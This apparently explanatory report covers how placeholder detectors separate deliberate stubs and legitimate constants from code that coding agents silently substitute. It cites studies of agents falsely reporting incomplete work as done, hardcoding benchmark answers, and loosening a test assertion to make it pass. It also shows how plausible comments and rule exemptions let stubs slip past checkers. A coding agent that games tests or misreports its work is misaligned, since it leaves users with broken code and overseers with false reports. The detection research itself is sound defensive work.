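# Telling intentional stubs and legitimate constants from silently substituted code

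## What is a placeholder detector, and when is its alarm false?

A placeholder detector is a tool that searches source code for stand-ins for work nobody has done yet, such as an empty function, a fixed number where a calculation belongs, or a comment marking code to be written later. Programmers have always left placeholders in unfinished software. The newer detectors target coding agents, systems in which a large language model (LLM) takes a task in ordinary language, edits a project's files, runs commands and reports what it did. Sometimes an agent puts in a placeholder and reports the job as done. But finished, correct software also contains plenty of code that looks just like a placeholder, so some alarms will be false.

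Agents now write enough code for this to matter. Amplifying (2026), a research site that tracks coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub and found that 17.8% carried a visible sign of an agent. Any agents that left no sign would raise that share.

### How an agent's change reaches the shared code

A request, or task specification, is everything that determines what the code should do. It includes the typed instruction, the ticket behind it, the team's agreed conventions, and any documented contract, which is what other code may rely on when calling the function.

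The agent works on a separate copy of the code and then proposes its changes as a pull request. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes how Copilot opens the pull request, pushes its changes and then asks for a review. If the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the change into the shared code.

According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an administrator can require a certain number of approving reviews before anyone merges, and can also require chosen automatic checks to finish as successful, skipped or neutral. A placeholder detector can be one of those required checks, which makes it a merge gate, or it can just leave a comment and let people decide.

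This process may involve little human review. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the developer who assigned the work to Copilot cannot give the required approval, so someone else must. But GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a newer option, off by default and still in preview, that counts Copilot's review toward the required number of approvals. If a team turns that on and also lets pull requests merge automatically once they meet every condition, a change could reach the shared code without a person reading it.

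### Stubs, placeholders and silence

A stub is a function or class that has the required signature (its name, inputs and type of output) but lacks the behaviour the signature suggests. Programmers often write stubs on purpose, especially in tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reproduces an example from the advertising library Prebid.js, where a test replaces the generator of unique identifiers with a version that always returns the same text, and replaces a settings lookup with one that always returns a timeout of 30. These fixed values make the test repeatable.

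"Placeholder" is the wider term for any code that stands in for unfinished work, such as a stub, a fixed value or a marker comment. *Decalage* (2026) sorted the stubs that small language models produced from written software requirements into empty bodies, bodies that only print something, and bodies with a comment such as "in a real implementation" where the logic should be. Under an ordinary prompt, 27.8% of all functions were stubs, and most of those were empty. That rate comes from small models working without design documents, so it can't be assumed to hold for the leading agents.

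Silent substitution needs more than a placeholder. The requester asked for real behaviour, the agent delivered a placeholder, and the agent did not tell the requester. An agent that writes "I left the tax calculation empty because I don't have the rates" has delivered unfinished work, openly. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, contains a staged example of the silence. An agent's own notes record that the implementation is not complete and that it has changed no files. Its final report then announces that all tests pass and leaves the gap out. (There was no placeholder in that case, only an untouched file, and the benchmark induced the behaviour, so it gives no idea of frequency.)

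The silence matters because the agent's report is often all that anyone reads. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 such claims that agents admitted to after a user objected, the largest group (110) overstated how complete the work was. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back against an agent and found inaccurate reporting in 22.58% of them.

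*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate. Of 23,247 pull requests by agents, 1.7% had a description badly at odds with the code. A difference in method helps explain the gap. Yang and colleagues counted a report if a single claim in it failed, while Gong and colleagues used a rough score meant to pick out only gross mismatches. Gong and colleagues also reviewed 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by hand, and the most common fault, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that the agent had not made. None of these figures measures silent substitution specifically, since many of the bad claims concern miscounted files or real fixes that did not work.

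### What a detector can go on

The easiest way for a detector to find placeholders is to search comments, names and error messages for words like "TODO", "stub" or "coming soon", which requires no understanding of the program. It can also search the syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds from the text, for functions that are empty or only return a fixed value. Many tools combine the two methods. Deslint's *no-placeholder-code*, a rule for JavaScript projects, looks for statements that throw an error with a message containing a phrase like "not implemented". Its example of bad code is a function for charging a customer that only throws such an error.

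Data-flow analysis goes further by tracing whether a function's inputs affect its result. Another method is to run the code and check its output. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *TESTJACK* for agents' solutions to benchmark tasks. An LLM wrote new tests from the text of each task, and a test counted only if the known correct solution passed it. Of 4,487 solutions that the benchmarks had accepted, 34.4% failed to do something the task required, though only some of those failures involved fixed values or stubs.

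Finally, an LLM judge can read the change and classify it as legitimate or not. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared such judges with hidden tests for catching agents that cheat on programming problems, for example by hardcoding the expected answers. The judge did very well in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little, but placeholder detection gets hard when the case is ambiguous.

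### One function, two requests

Take an online shop whose code contains this:

```python
def shipping_cost(order):
    return 5.00
```

Suppose the request was to calculate the shipping cost from the order's weight and destination, using the carrier's rate table. The agent wrote the function above and reported that shipping costs were done. A customer sending a 20-kilogram parcel to another continent is now charged 5.00. An alarm on this function is correct because this is a silent substitution.

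Now suppose the request was: "We charge a flat 5.00 for shipping on every order. Put that in one function so that the checkout and the invoices agree." The same two lines are now correct and complete. The 5.00 is a legitimate constant, a fixed value that correctly implements the request, so an alarm on it is false.

A detector extracts the same information from the function in both cases. The function contains no suspicious word, its body is one fixed value, `order` has no effect on the result, and every test order gives 5.00.

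Yao and colleagues examined an agent's solution to a benchmark task from the Open Library project. The code had to move readers' notes from one book record to another and return, among other things, the number of notes that could not move because of a conflict. The agent's code returned a literal 1 whenever there was any conflict. It passed the official test, which contained exactly one conflict, but its answer is wrong when there are two. However, the example in the task description included the phrase "one failure", and Yao and colleagues accept that the literal alone does not prove gaming. Tests of other required behaviour gave firmer evidence. For example, a note that had no conflict should still have moved, but it did not.

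### Counting right and wrong alarms

A detector either raises an alarm on a change or does not. Leaving aside openly reported placeholders for now, the change either is a silent substitution or meets its request. This gives four possible outcomes for `shipping_cost`.

| | The request was for carrier rates | The request was for a flat 5.00 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True positive: the detector caught a placeholder | False positive: the detector flagged correct code |
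| **No alarm** | False negative: the placeholder slipped through | True negative: correct code passed in peace |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm. Say a team checks 100 changes, of which 10 are silent substitutions, and the detector raises 12 alarms, eight correct and four false. Precision is 8 out of 12, or two thirds, and recall is 8 out of 10, because the detector missed two substitutions. The other 86 changes are true negatives. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here because the detector scores 94%, but a tool that never raised an alarm would score 90% on the same changes without finding any substitutions.

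Raising one of the two measures often lowers the other. If the team loosens the rule to flag every function that returns a fixed value, it may catch all 10 cases but raise 40 alarms in total, which lowers precision to one quarter. Gong and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested ways of spotting misleading pull request descriptions on 600 hand-labelled examples. Their scoring rule had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548. A method that compared the meaning of text and code numerically raised recall to 0.786, but only about one in twelve of its alarms was correct.

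A better method can improve precision and recall at once. Yang and colleagues first asked an LLM whether an agent's report contained unfaithful claims, which gave 78.75% precision and 59.71% recall. Their detector, FaithDetector, used the same model but directed it to the kinds of misstatement they had catalogued, and reached 90.93% precision and 86.98% recall. FaithDetector judges reports, not code, so these numbers don't predict how well a placeholder detector would perform.

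### Where false alarms come from

The simplest cause of a false alarm is that the tool misinterprets the code. *Plothole* is a small detector that uses an LLM to look for unfinished work, and its developer published some of its output in *Finding Plotholes in AI-Assisted Code*. A run over 98 files produced 11 findings. The only high-severity finding was an "explicit TODO" at a comment reading "Get dashboard data", which described working code. In another project, the tool reported that a login check accepted any non-empty key, but the code went on to look the key up in the user database. A misleading comment about debugging just above the check probably caused the error.

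Other alarms are accurate but don't matter to the people who receive them. *Plothole* also suggested a dedicated address for registering new machines, where the program was reusing an existing one. The developer of a prototype may already know about the reuse and have no plans to change it. Similarly, an alarm on a placeholder that the agent openly reported gives the requester no new information. Some of these alarms are not false positives under the strict definition, which covers only alarms on code that meets the request. Developers still ignore them, so researchers who count by the developer's reaction call them effective false positives.

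An alarm is also false when the tool correctly detects that a function returns a fixed value or does nothing, but somebody asked for that behaviour. The flat-rate `shipping_cost` and the Prebid.js test stubs are examples. LLM judges are prone to a similar error. When Tang and colleagues had a model extract agents' failures from session logs, it flagged departures from its own standard of good behaviour even where the developer was content. It also counted as failures things that depended on files missing from the log. A second pass, which checked each finding against the conversation, removed nearly half of the 29,896 records. Yang and colleagues describe a milder case, in which FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted that the command had done what it normally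 does.

You can't always tell from an alarm which of these causes produced it. *Plothole* reported `NotImplementedError` in two test files, where stubs are usually intentional. But `NotImplementedError` is a Python exception and the files were written in Go, so the model may have flagged a piece of test data or reported something that wasn't there.

The rest of this report is mainly about alarms on wanted code, because they are the hardest to get rid of. Better parsers and stronger models reduce misreadings, and a team can switch off rules it finds petty. Neither helps with the flat-rate `shipping_cost`, because the tool already interprets that code correctly and is missing only the request it was written to meet.

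## When is an empty or unimplemented function correct?

An empty function often comes with evidence that it is intentional, which the flat-rate `shipping_cost` lacked. A keyword beside the function, or the kind of file it is in, can show that the working code belongs elsewhere or that there is no work to do. Tool makers use such evidence to write exemptions, which are conditions under which a rule reports nothing. Exemptions prevent many false alarms, but each one also makes the rule miss some unfinished functions.

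### Declarations whose code lives elsewhere

An abstract method states what every subclass must provide and leaves the work to the subclasses. Suppose the online shop uses several carriers:

```python
class Carrier(ABC):
    @abstractmethod
    def quote(self, order: Order) -> float:
        ...

class FlatRateCarrier(Carrier):
    def quote(self, order: Order) -> float:
        return 5.00
```

Python's ellipsis (`...`) is a valid function body that does nothing. `Carrier` has no price to calculate because each carrier charges differently. Python also raises an error if code tries to create an object from a class that still has an abstract method, so nobody can request a quote from a bare `Carrier` by accident.

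A protocol does a similar job without requiring inheritance. Python's *Protocols*, a chapter of the language's typing specification, gives this example:

```python
class SupportsClose(Protocol):
    def close(self) -> None:
        ...
```

Any class with a matching `close` method counts as a `SupportsClose`, even if its programmer didn't know about the protocol. A protocol method may also contain real code, which classes can use if they explicitly inherit from the protocol. So one protocol can correctly contain both empty and implemented methods.

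Overload declarations describe one function several times. Mypy, a program that checks the declared types in Python code without running it, makes sure that every call fits at least one of the descriptions, according to mypy's *Error codes enabled by default*. The shop could use them to read the weight field of a form, which customers may leave blank:

```python
@overload
def read_weight(field: None) -> None: ...
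@overload
def read_weight(field: str) -> float: ...
def read_weight(field: str | None) -> float | None:
    return None if field is None else float(field)
```

The two empty versions specify for the type checker that the function returns `None` for `None` and a number for a string. Only the last version runs when the program calls the function.

Type-stub files, whose names end in `.pyi`, contain only signatures. Type checkers and editors read them, but Python never executes them. Astral's rule *non-empty-stub-body (PYI010)* flags a function in these files if it has a body, which is the opposite of what a placeholder detector does.

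### Functions that do nothing on purpose

Some empty functions do run, and doing nothing is the right behaviour. A user of SonarSource's code checker described a typical case in *Methods should not be empty(S1186) vs virtual functions*. In the user's C++ program, a base class has one method for each event that might occur:

```cpp
class ListenerBase {
    virtual void onEventA() {}
    virtual void onEventB() {}
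    virtual void onEventC() {}
};
```

A subclass can override a `virtual` method, replacing it with its own version. Each listener overrides only the methods for the events it handles. These optional methods have to be empty rather than abstract, because otherwise every listener would have to implement the ones it doesn't use.

A blank override switches off something that the parent class does. DeepSource, a code-review service, raised an alarm on this one in a test of file uploads:

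```python
class FileObj(BytesIO):
    def close(self):
        pass
```

`BytesIO` is a file held in memory, and closing it discards the contents. The empty `close` presumably lets the test read the uploaded data after the program has called `close`.

The Null Object pattern applies the same idea to a whole object. The shop sends receipts by email or text message, but some customers want neither:

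```python
class NoReceipts:
    def send(self, order: Order) -> None:
        pass
```

The checkout can now call `receipts.send(order)` for everyone, without first asking at every call whether there is anything to send.

In Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, an empty function can change how a contract behaves. A contract with `receive() external payable {}` accepts plain payments, which it would normally reject without such a function, so Foundry's *Empty block* rule exempts `receive`.

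### Refusals and requested skeletons

A class may also be right to refuse an operation. In Java, `List.of("small", "large")` creates a list that can't change, and calling `add` on it throws an `UnsupportedOperationException`. The `List` interface includes `add` but documents it as an optional operation, so this list meets its contract by refusing. A class of the shop's own can do the same:

```java
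@Override
public boolean add(Carrier carrier) {
    throw new UnsupportedOperationException();
}
```

The contract lets a list leave an optional method such as `add` unsupported, but the method must then throw a specific exception. An `add` that silently did nothing would break the contract, because the caller would believe the new element was in the list. `size` is not optional, so a list whose `size` threw that exception would also break the contract.

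Finally, somebody may ask for a skeleton so that other work can start, as in the request "Write out the functions of the returns module with their types, and leave the bodies to the warehouse team."

```python
def open_return(order: Order, reason: str) -> ReturnCase:
    raise NotImplementedError

def refund_amount(case: ReturnCase) -> float:
    raise NotImplementedError
```

Other programmers can now write code that calls these functions. But nothing in the language distinguishes this skeleton from abandoned work. Unless somebody marks it as unfinished, it is acceptable only if the request was for a skeleton.

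### How mypy decides

Mypy's `empty-body` error rests on a simple fact about Python: a function that reaches its end without returning anything returns `None`. A function that promises a number and has an empty body therefore breaks its own signature. This is how the check treats several variations:

```python
def weight(order: Order) -> float:
    pass                         # error

def volume(order: Order) -> float:
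    raise NotImplementedError    # no error

def send_receipt(order: Order) -> None:
    pass                         # no error

class Carrier(ABC):
    @abstractmethod
    def quote(self, order: Order) -> float:
        pass                     # no error

    def name(self) -> str:
        pass                     # error
```

mypy first checks whether the body is one of four it treats as trivial: a `pass` statement, an ellipsis, a docstring (text describing the function) or `raise NotImplementedError`. The last doesn't cause an `empty-body` error, because a function that raises an exception never returns a value of the wrong type. mypy then checks the signature. The signature of `send_receipt` declares no return value, so an empty body is consistent with it. By default, mypy doesn't check the bodies of functions without type annotations.

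Whether a function that declares a return value can have an empty body depends on the context. Mypy allows an empty body in an abstract method, a protocol method or a type-stub file. A method in an abstract class must itself have the `@abstractmethod` decorator for mypy to allow its empty body, as the `name` example shows.

Two further checks back up the exemption for abstract methods. One reports any attempt to instantiate a class that has an unimplemented abstract method. The other reports a subclass that calls the parent's trivial version through `super()`. Mypy treats an empty protocol method as abstract even without the `@abstractmethod` decorator, so a class that inherits from the protocol must implement it.

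The developers of type checkers disagree about what an unimplemented body looks like. In a Python forum thread, *Calling abstract methods*, the developer of pyright proposed counting the ellipsis, a lone docstring and `raise NotImplementedError` as unimplemented, but `pass` as a real implementation. Sometimes several classes each call the next one's version of a method through `super()`, and an abstract base method containing `pass` gives that chain a safe place to end. Another participant wanted mypy, another type checker, to keep treating `pass` as trivial because its users were used to that. `pass` and the ellipsis both do nothing when Python runs them, so any difference between them is a convention about what the programmer meant.

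Developers of new tools have to rediscover these exemptions. For example, the type checker Pyrefly reported a missing return statement in protocol methods that contained only a docstring, and AryanBagade proposed a patch in *Fix*.

### Why mypy became stricter

Mypy used to allow an empty body in any function, whatever return type it declared. In *Handle empty function bodies safely*, an issue on mypy's public tracker, JukkaL (2016) explained that this mostly helped with abstract methods but was unsound, because programs could still call the empty functions. JukkaL proposed allowing empty bodies only in abstract methods.

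Another mypy developer saw no hurry, expecting far more empty functions to be intentional than forgotten. A practical obstacle was that mypy's own tests used empty functions everywhere. The developer's expectation was a guess about code that people wrote in 2016, and it may not hold for code written by language models, as the many empty stubs in the *Decalage* experiment suggest.

One developer suggested that mypy treat only an ellipsis as a deliberately empty body and check `pass` like any other body, which would have given programmers a way to state their intention. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, objected that Python 2, which mypy still supported, did not allow a lone ellipsis as a function body.

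The issue stayed open for almost six years. Near the end, a user posted an example of a function that the old rule had allowed. It was declared to return an integer but contained only a docstring and a comment in which the programmer admitted getting distracted before writing the body.

Version 0.990 introduced the stricter check, and mypy (2022) acknowledged in the release notes that the old behaviour "could hide bugs". The change also caused errors in code that had passed for years. In *0.990 reports error for function with body that is just ellipsis*, haxtibal (2022) reported the new error as a bug and quoted documentation that still described the old exemption. JukkaL replied that the change was intentional. A participant in the forum thread later called it one of mypy's most disruptive changes in years. The `--allow-empty-bodies` option restores the old behaviour.

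### Sonar's rule S1186 and its relatives

Mypy looks for broken promises about types, so it has no objection to an empty `send_receipt`. Rules about code quality start from emptiness itself. The best known is rule S1186, "Methods should not be empty", from SonarSource, a company that makes code-analysis tools. SonarSource's *Java static code analysis* lists three reasons why a method might have no body, and a remedy for each:

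| Why the method is empty | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Somebody forgot to write it | Write the body |
| The operation is not supported yet, or never will be | Throw an exception |
| It is an intentionally blank override | Explain the reason in a comment inside the method |

The middle row covers two different situations, since "never will be" describes Java's unchangeable list and "not yet" describes a placeholder. After the remedy, both methods throw an exception, so they are no longer empty and S1186 doesn't flag them. Deslint's rule from the previous section does flag the remedy if the exception's message contains "not implemented".

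For Java, the rule makes these exceptions:

- methods with a comment that explains why they are empty
- constructors (the code that sets up a new object) that take no arguments, if they are not public or if the class has other constructors
- empty methods in abstract classes
- methods marked `@Pointcut`

The last exception comes from AspectJ, an extension of Java that lets a programmer attach extra code, such as logging, to many places in a program at once. A pointcut describes those places, and the empty method under it only names that description.

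For C#, SonarSource instead exempts empty virtual methods, since the base class may not need any behaviour, and empty overrides of abstract methods, since the language requires the subclass to implement them. It also exempts empty overrides in test code.

For Python, DeepSource's *Function/method with an empty body* (PTC-W0049) is close to the Java rule. It accepts a function that contains a comment, a docstring or `raise NotImplementedError`. DeepSource and mypy therefore miss different cases. The forgotten function above passes DeepSource because it has a docstring and a comment, but fails mypy because its declared return type is a number. An empty `send_receipt` without a comment or docstring passes mypy but fails DeepSource. `raise NotImplementedError` passes both.

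Other tools make different exceptions. A JetBrains inspection for Java reports do-nothing methods in abstract classes, which Sonar exempts, and recommends making them abstract. Klocwork's *CS.METHOD.EMPTY*, a rule for C#, skips every abstract, virtual and override method, although its documentation gives forgotten placeholders as the main reason for the rule. In Foundry, a comment does not exempt an empty body.

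Foundry's choice makes sense, because the comment exemption is so easy to satisfy. In *java:S1186 FP for default constructors in java 21+?*, a thread on SonarSource's forum, Jesper described adding an empty constructor to satisfy one tool and then a comment inside it to satisfy Sonar. A reply rejected a new setting for such cases because the workaround, `// empty`, takes only eight extra characters. A tool that accepts that comment checks only that somebody noticed the empty body, not why it is empty.

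### Substitutions that pass through the exemptions

Suppose that in each of the following cases the agent reports the task as done. The first request is to add card refunds, and the agent writes:

```python
class CardPayments(ABC):
    @abstractmethod
    def refund(self, payment_id: str) -> Receipt:
        """Return the money to the customer's card."""
```

Mypy raises no `empty-body` error because the method is abstract. If other code in the shop creates a `CardPayments` object, mypy's check on abstract classes will report it. But if the page that uses refunds is next week's task, that code doesn't exist yet and mypy reports nothing.

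Searching for a concrete subclass that implements `refund` would expose the gap. JetBrains' *Code inspection* describes a similar search across a whole project, which finds virtual methods that no subclass overrides so that programmers can remove an unnecessary `virtual`. That search only covers classes that have subclasses, whereas a placeholder detector would also need to report an abstract class with none. It would then raise false alarms on libraries, whose users write the subclasses in their own projects. Even if the detector finds a subclass, that subclass's `refund` may also be empty.

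Comments open a wider gap. The next request is to put the goods back in stock when a payment fails:

```java
@Override
public void onPaymentFailed(Order order) {
    // Nothing to do: the payment provider retries automatically.
}
```

Sonar's rule S1186 does not report an empty method if a comment inside it explains why it is empty. People have to think of a reason to write such a comment, but a language model can easily produce a plausible one for any empty method, whether or not it is true. Suppose the comment in an empty handler for failed payments says that the payment provider retries. An LLM judge with access to the project could look for evidence of that. But the comment could be true and the method still wrong, because the goods have to go back in stock anyway. A test that makes a payment fail and then counts the stock would catch the substitution.

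In C#, no comment is necessary. Say the abstract class `OrderStore` declares `Save`, and the request is for a version that writes orders to a database:

```csharp
public override void Save(Order order) { }
```

The C# compiler rejects a concrete subclass that doesn't implement an inherited abstract `Save` method, so an agent that is only trying to get the project to compile has a reason to write an empty one. Sonar exempts the empty method for nearly the same reason. A team can catch such stubs with a contract test, a single set of tests that it runs against every subclass. Here the test would save an order, load it again and compare the two. The team first has to decide whether the contract requires saving, because a subclass built for trial runs may discard orders on purpose.

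A method that declares an operation unsupported can also hide missing work. An agent that should have implemented `refund` in Java can instead make it throw `UnsupportedOperationException("Refunds are not supported")`, and S1186 will not flag it. A detector could check the interface's documentation to see whether `refund` is optional and search the shop's code for callers that depend on it.

The remaining exemptions are narrower, but each has a gap of the same sort.

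| Reason for silence | Silent substitution that passes | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol method | A `RateTable` protocol and a function that needs one, but no class with any rates | Search for a matching class and for code that passes one in |
| Overload declaration | Declared versions for numbers and for text, but the working version raises `NotImplementedError` for text | One test for each declared version |
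| Type-stub file | `refunds.pyi` declares `refund`, but `refunds.py` does not contain it | Compare the declarations with the running module |
| No value promised (mypy) | `send_receipt` contains only `pass` | Place an order and look for the receipt |
| Optional hook | `onLowStock` should reorder goods, but is empty in the base class and in every subclass | Search for an override, then run the case |
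| Constructor | The no-argument constructor should load the shop's currency but is empty | Create an object and read its currency |
| Pointcut | A description of every refund in the program, with no logging attached | Search for code that uses the pointcut |
| `receive` in Solidity | The contract takes the money but does not credit the sender | Pay the contract and read the balance |
| Null Object with a comment | The shop's live settings choose `NoReceipts` for every customer | Find out which object the live settings create |

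Stubtest, which the mypy release notes describe as a way to test that type stubs match their implementations, can already do the comparison for type-stub files. It would report a missing `refund`, but not a `refund` with the right signature and an empty body. Mypy itself might also fail to detect the empty body, because it reads a module's type-stub file instead of its source when both exist.

A detector needs only the code to run most of the searches in the table, but each test also needs an expected result, which comes from the request.

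### A requested stub can still be wrong

Sonar's exemption for test code in C# makes sense because tests need objects that do very little. But a stub that belongs in a test can still be the wrong one. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when models write the stand-ins for a test. In the paper, "stub" means only the prepared response that a stand-in gives when the program calls it. The stand-in itself is a mock object, and a mock assertion checks how the program used it.

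Their introductory example shows why a stub's behavior matters. A payment function should retry a charge only if the bank's server times out, making at most three attempts. The test replaces the bank with a mock object whose stub reports a timeout on the first call and approves the charge on the second. A mock assertion requires exactly two calls. A faulty version of the function charges a third time after the approval. Both versions report success, so only the number of calls reveals the fault. If the stub approved the first call, the test would never reach the retry.

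Ning and colleagues built a benchmark of 165 tasks, 59 in Java and 106 in Python, from well-known open-source projects. For each task they took a working set of tests, removed the mock objects, stubs and mock assertions, and asked a model to restore them, so every stub was requested. They tested six language models on their own and three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent), all three running on DeepSeek-v4-pro.

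Agents, which can run their tests, read the errors and try again, were much better at producing tests that ran and passed. On the Java tasks, DeepSeek alone reached a pass rate of 44.1%, and the agents built on it reached between 71.2% and 88.7%.

The stubs did not improve to match. Ning and colleagues compared each one with the original using F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. On the Python tasks, the models working alone averaged 67.6% for stubs and 72.4% for mock assertions, while the agents averaged 49.5% and 44.6%. On Java, the agents were about six points ahead for stubs and roughly level for assertions. The scoring was harsh because it counted a stub as wrong if it returned a different but equally suitable value. The averages also compare six models with agents that all used the same model.

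A second measurement does not require an exact match. Ning and colleagues planted faults in how the program called its dependencies, for example by repeating a call, dropping one or changing the order. They kept only the faults that the original mock assertions caught but the tests' ordinary checks on results missed. Across all nine models and agents, the generated tests that passed on the correct program caught an average of 70.9% of these faults in Java and 85.9% in Python. In Python, DeepSeek caught 97.5% on its own, while the three agents built on it caught between 69.9% and 89.8%.

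Part of the explanation is that agents may loosen an assertion when a test fails. In a task from the Zipkin project, the original test required exactly two calls to a method that looks up a version number. Claude Code first wrote an assertion that expected one call, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to "at least once", which made the test pass but would also let a program that made five calls pass.

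Stubs could be just as weak. In a task from the trading library Tqsdk, the original stub returned a specific series of numbers with some values missing, and an agent replaced it with a series of all ones. The test checked only the length of the result, so it passed. In a task from Apollo, a configuration system, the original stub returned "true" only for one combination of inputs and "false" otherwise. The agent's version always returned "true", so the test could no longer show whether the program had sent the right inputs.

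When Ning and colleagues raised the agents' time limit from five minutes to ten, the average score for stubs fell from 49.5% to 47.3% in Python and by about seven points in Java.

A detector that exempts test code skips these stubs, and one that includes test code can't tell the good stubs from the bad ones because both return fixed responses. Planting faults works better because it shows what the test can still detect. If somebody changes the payment function to charge a third time and the test still passes, either the stub or the assertion is too weak.

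## When is a fixed return value or default correct?

A fixed return value can hide missing work better than an empty function, because the caller always gets a plausible answer. Such a placeholder may run for months before anyone checks its answers. Legitimate constants come in four main kinds, and each has a silent substitution that looks just like it.

### Four legitimate constants and their doubles

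A contract can require a class to have a method even though the answer never varies for that class. In the online shop, every carrier must report whether it delivers to a given postcode:

```java
interface Carrier {
    boolean deliversTo(String postcode);
}

final class NationalPost implements Carrier {
    @Override
    public boolean deliversTo(String postcode) { return true; }
}

final class BikeCourier implements Carrier {
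    @Override
    public boolean deliversTo(String postcode) { return true; }
}
```

The national post has a legal duty to serve every address, so always returning `true` is correct. The bike courier was supposed to accept only city-centre postcodes, so always returning `true` lets customers in the suburbs choose a courier that will never reach them.

A business rule can be a fixed number, like the flat shipping rate:

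```java
static int returnDays(Product product)     { return 30; }
static int warrantyMonths(Product product) { return 24; }
```

The shop gives customers 30 days to return anything they buy, so the first method is complete. Warranties depend on the manufacturer, and the second method was supposed to look them up in the product database.

A configuration default is a value that the program uses unless somebody sets another one. These two lines read settings from the environment, a set of named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts:

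```python
CARRIER_TIMEOUT = float(os.environ.get("CARRIER_TIMEOUT", "30"))
DOLLARS_PER_EURO = float(os.environ.get("DOLLARS_PER_EURO", "1.08"))
```

Waiting up to 30 seconds for a carrier's reply is a reasonable default, and an operator can change it. The second line was supposed to fetch each day's exchange rate from a bank. Instead, it defaults to 1.08, and the shop uses that rate unless somebody sets the variable every morning.

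The last kind is a feature flag, a switch that turns a code path on or off without a new release. Here the flag is off, and customers see a date five days after the order:

```python
def delivery_date(order):
    if flag_is_on("carrier-dates"):
        return date_from_carrier(order)
    return order.placed + timedelta(days=5)

def date_from_carrier(order):
    pass  # TODO: ask the carrier
```

This code is a good first step if the request was "Set up a flag for carrier dates, and we'll build them over the next two weeks". It is a silent substitution if the request was "Show the carrier's own delivery date, behind a flag so that we can enable it on Monday" and the agent reported the job as done.

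### Sonar's rule S3400

SonarSource's S3400, "Methods should not return constants", is the rule that comes closest to detecting fixed return values. It reports a Java method whose only statement returns a constant, such as a `getBestNumber()` that returns 12. SonarSource objects to such methods because a call adds a little overhead and because programmers will probably assume that the method does something more. The fix is to declare a constant instead.

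That remedy takes for granted that the value is right. Applied to the warranty method, it gives:

```java
static final int WARRANTY_MONTHS = 24;
```

Removing the unused `product` parameter clears the warning but makes the placeholder harder to spot, because the parameter was the best sign that the answer should depend on the product. An agent told to clear all of Sonar's warnings could make this change without anyone thinking about warranties.

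The first of S3400's three exceptions covers methods that override another method, including both versions of `deliversTo`. A constant can't replace them because the interface requires a method. As a result, the rule correctly avoids flagging the national post's version, but it doesn't flag the bike courier's either.

The second exception covers methods with annotations, which are labels that other software reads. SonarSource mentions Spring's `@RequestMapping`, which tells the Spring web framework to call a method when a request arrives at a certain address:

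```java
@RequestMapping("/health")
String health() { return "OK"; }
```

Monitoring software often calls an address like this only to check whether the program is running, and then a fixed "OK" is enough. But if the request was to report "OK" only when the database and the payment provider both respond, the method would wrongly return "OK" during an outage, and S3400 would not flag it because of the annotation.

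The third and widest exception covers every method that a subclass could override. Java allows overriding by default, so the exception applies to any method that is not `final`, `private` or `static` and is not in a record (a compact class for holding data) or a final class. If the agent had left out `static` and put `warrantyMonths` in an ordinary class, the rule would not have reported it.

This exception grew out of complaints. In *csharpsquid:S3400 should not apply to default interface implementations*, m-gallesio showed the C# rule flagging an interface's default version of a method because it returned `true`, even though another class implemented the same method with a value that could change. SonarSource confirmed the false positive. Belle reported the opposite problem in *A false negative about the rule RSPEC-3400*, where the Java rule ignored `getTrue()` and `getFalse()`. A SonarSource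 developer explained that methods returning true or false often carry a fixed default for subclasses to replace, and opened a ticket to bring them under the rule. Exempting overridable methods avoids flagging those defaults without skipping every method that returns a boolean.

The rule also misses some methods that return a fixed value, which its description does not mention. In *False negative java:S3400*, MarkLee131 put a fixed text in a one-item list and took it out again, and the rule stopped reporting the method. SonarSource replied that the rule recognises only a literal, a value written directly after `return`. For the same reason, the rule probably also misses a method containing `return WARRANTY_MONTHS;`, which is ordinary code, whereas few people would write the one-item list by accident.

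### A default priority of 6

One false alarm on SonarSource's forum shows what an exemption can and can't establish. Alain_Picard reported that S3400 flagged this method in an abstract class:

```java
protected int getPriority() {
    return 6;
}
```

The class was a base class for renderers, and the method's documentation gave 6 as the default priority. Picard had silenced the alarm with a comment explaining that subclasses were supposed to override or extend the method, but argued that the rule should not have fired.

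Someone replied that Picard could move the 6 into a constant with a meaningful name or, if every subclass had its own fixed priority, pass the number to the constructor. SonarSource then accepted the report as a false positive and opened a ticket to improve the rule. The current exception for overridable methods covers Picard's code.

A tool can tell from the Java keywords whether a subclass can override `getPriority`, but not whether the designer wants subclasses to override it, because the keywords would be the same if the designer had never thought about subclasses.

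A detector could search the project for subclasses. If it finds three renderers with priorities of 2, 4 and 9, the 6 is very probably a real default. If it finds none, the renderers may be in other projects or not yet written, as with any abstract class. Or somebody may have asked an agent to calculate the priority from the item on the screen, and the agent returned 6 instead. Picard's comment resolved the question for a human reader because Picard knew the design.

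Sonar's exemption checks the keywords instead of the design. This is sensible for a rule about tidiness, where a missed case does little harm. In a placeholder detector, the same exemption would let through most fixed values in ordinary Java classes.

### Several returns with one value

Fixed values become more suspicious when a method has several branches and returns the same thing from each. Suppose the agent had written:

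```java
static int warrantyMonths(Product product) {
    if (product.isRefurbished()) {
        return 24;
    }
    return 24;
}
```

The code distinguishes refurbished products from new ones but then treats them alike. Sonar's rule S3516, "Methods returns should not be invariant", flags methods like this. SonarSource says a single fixed return may be poor design but is harmless, while returning the same value on every path is "surely a bug".

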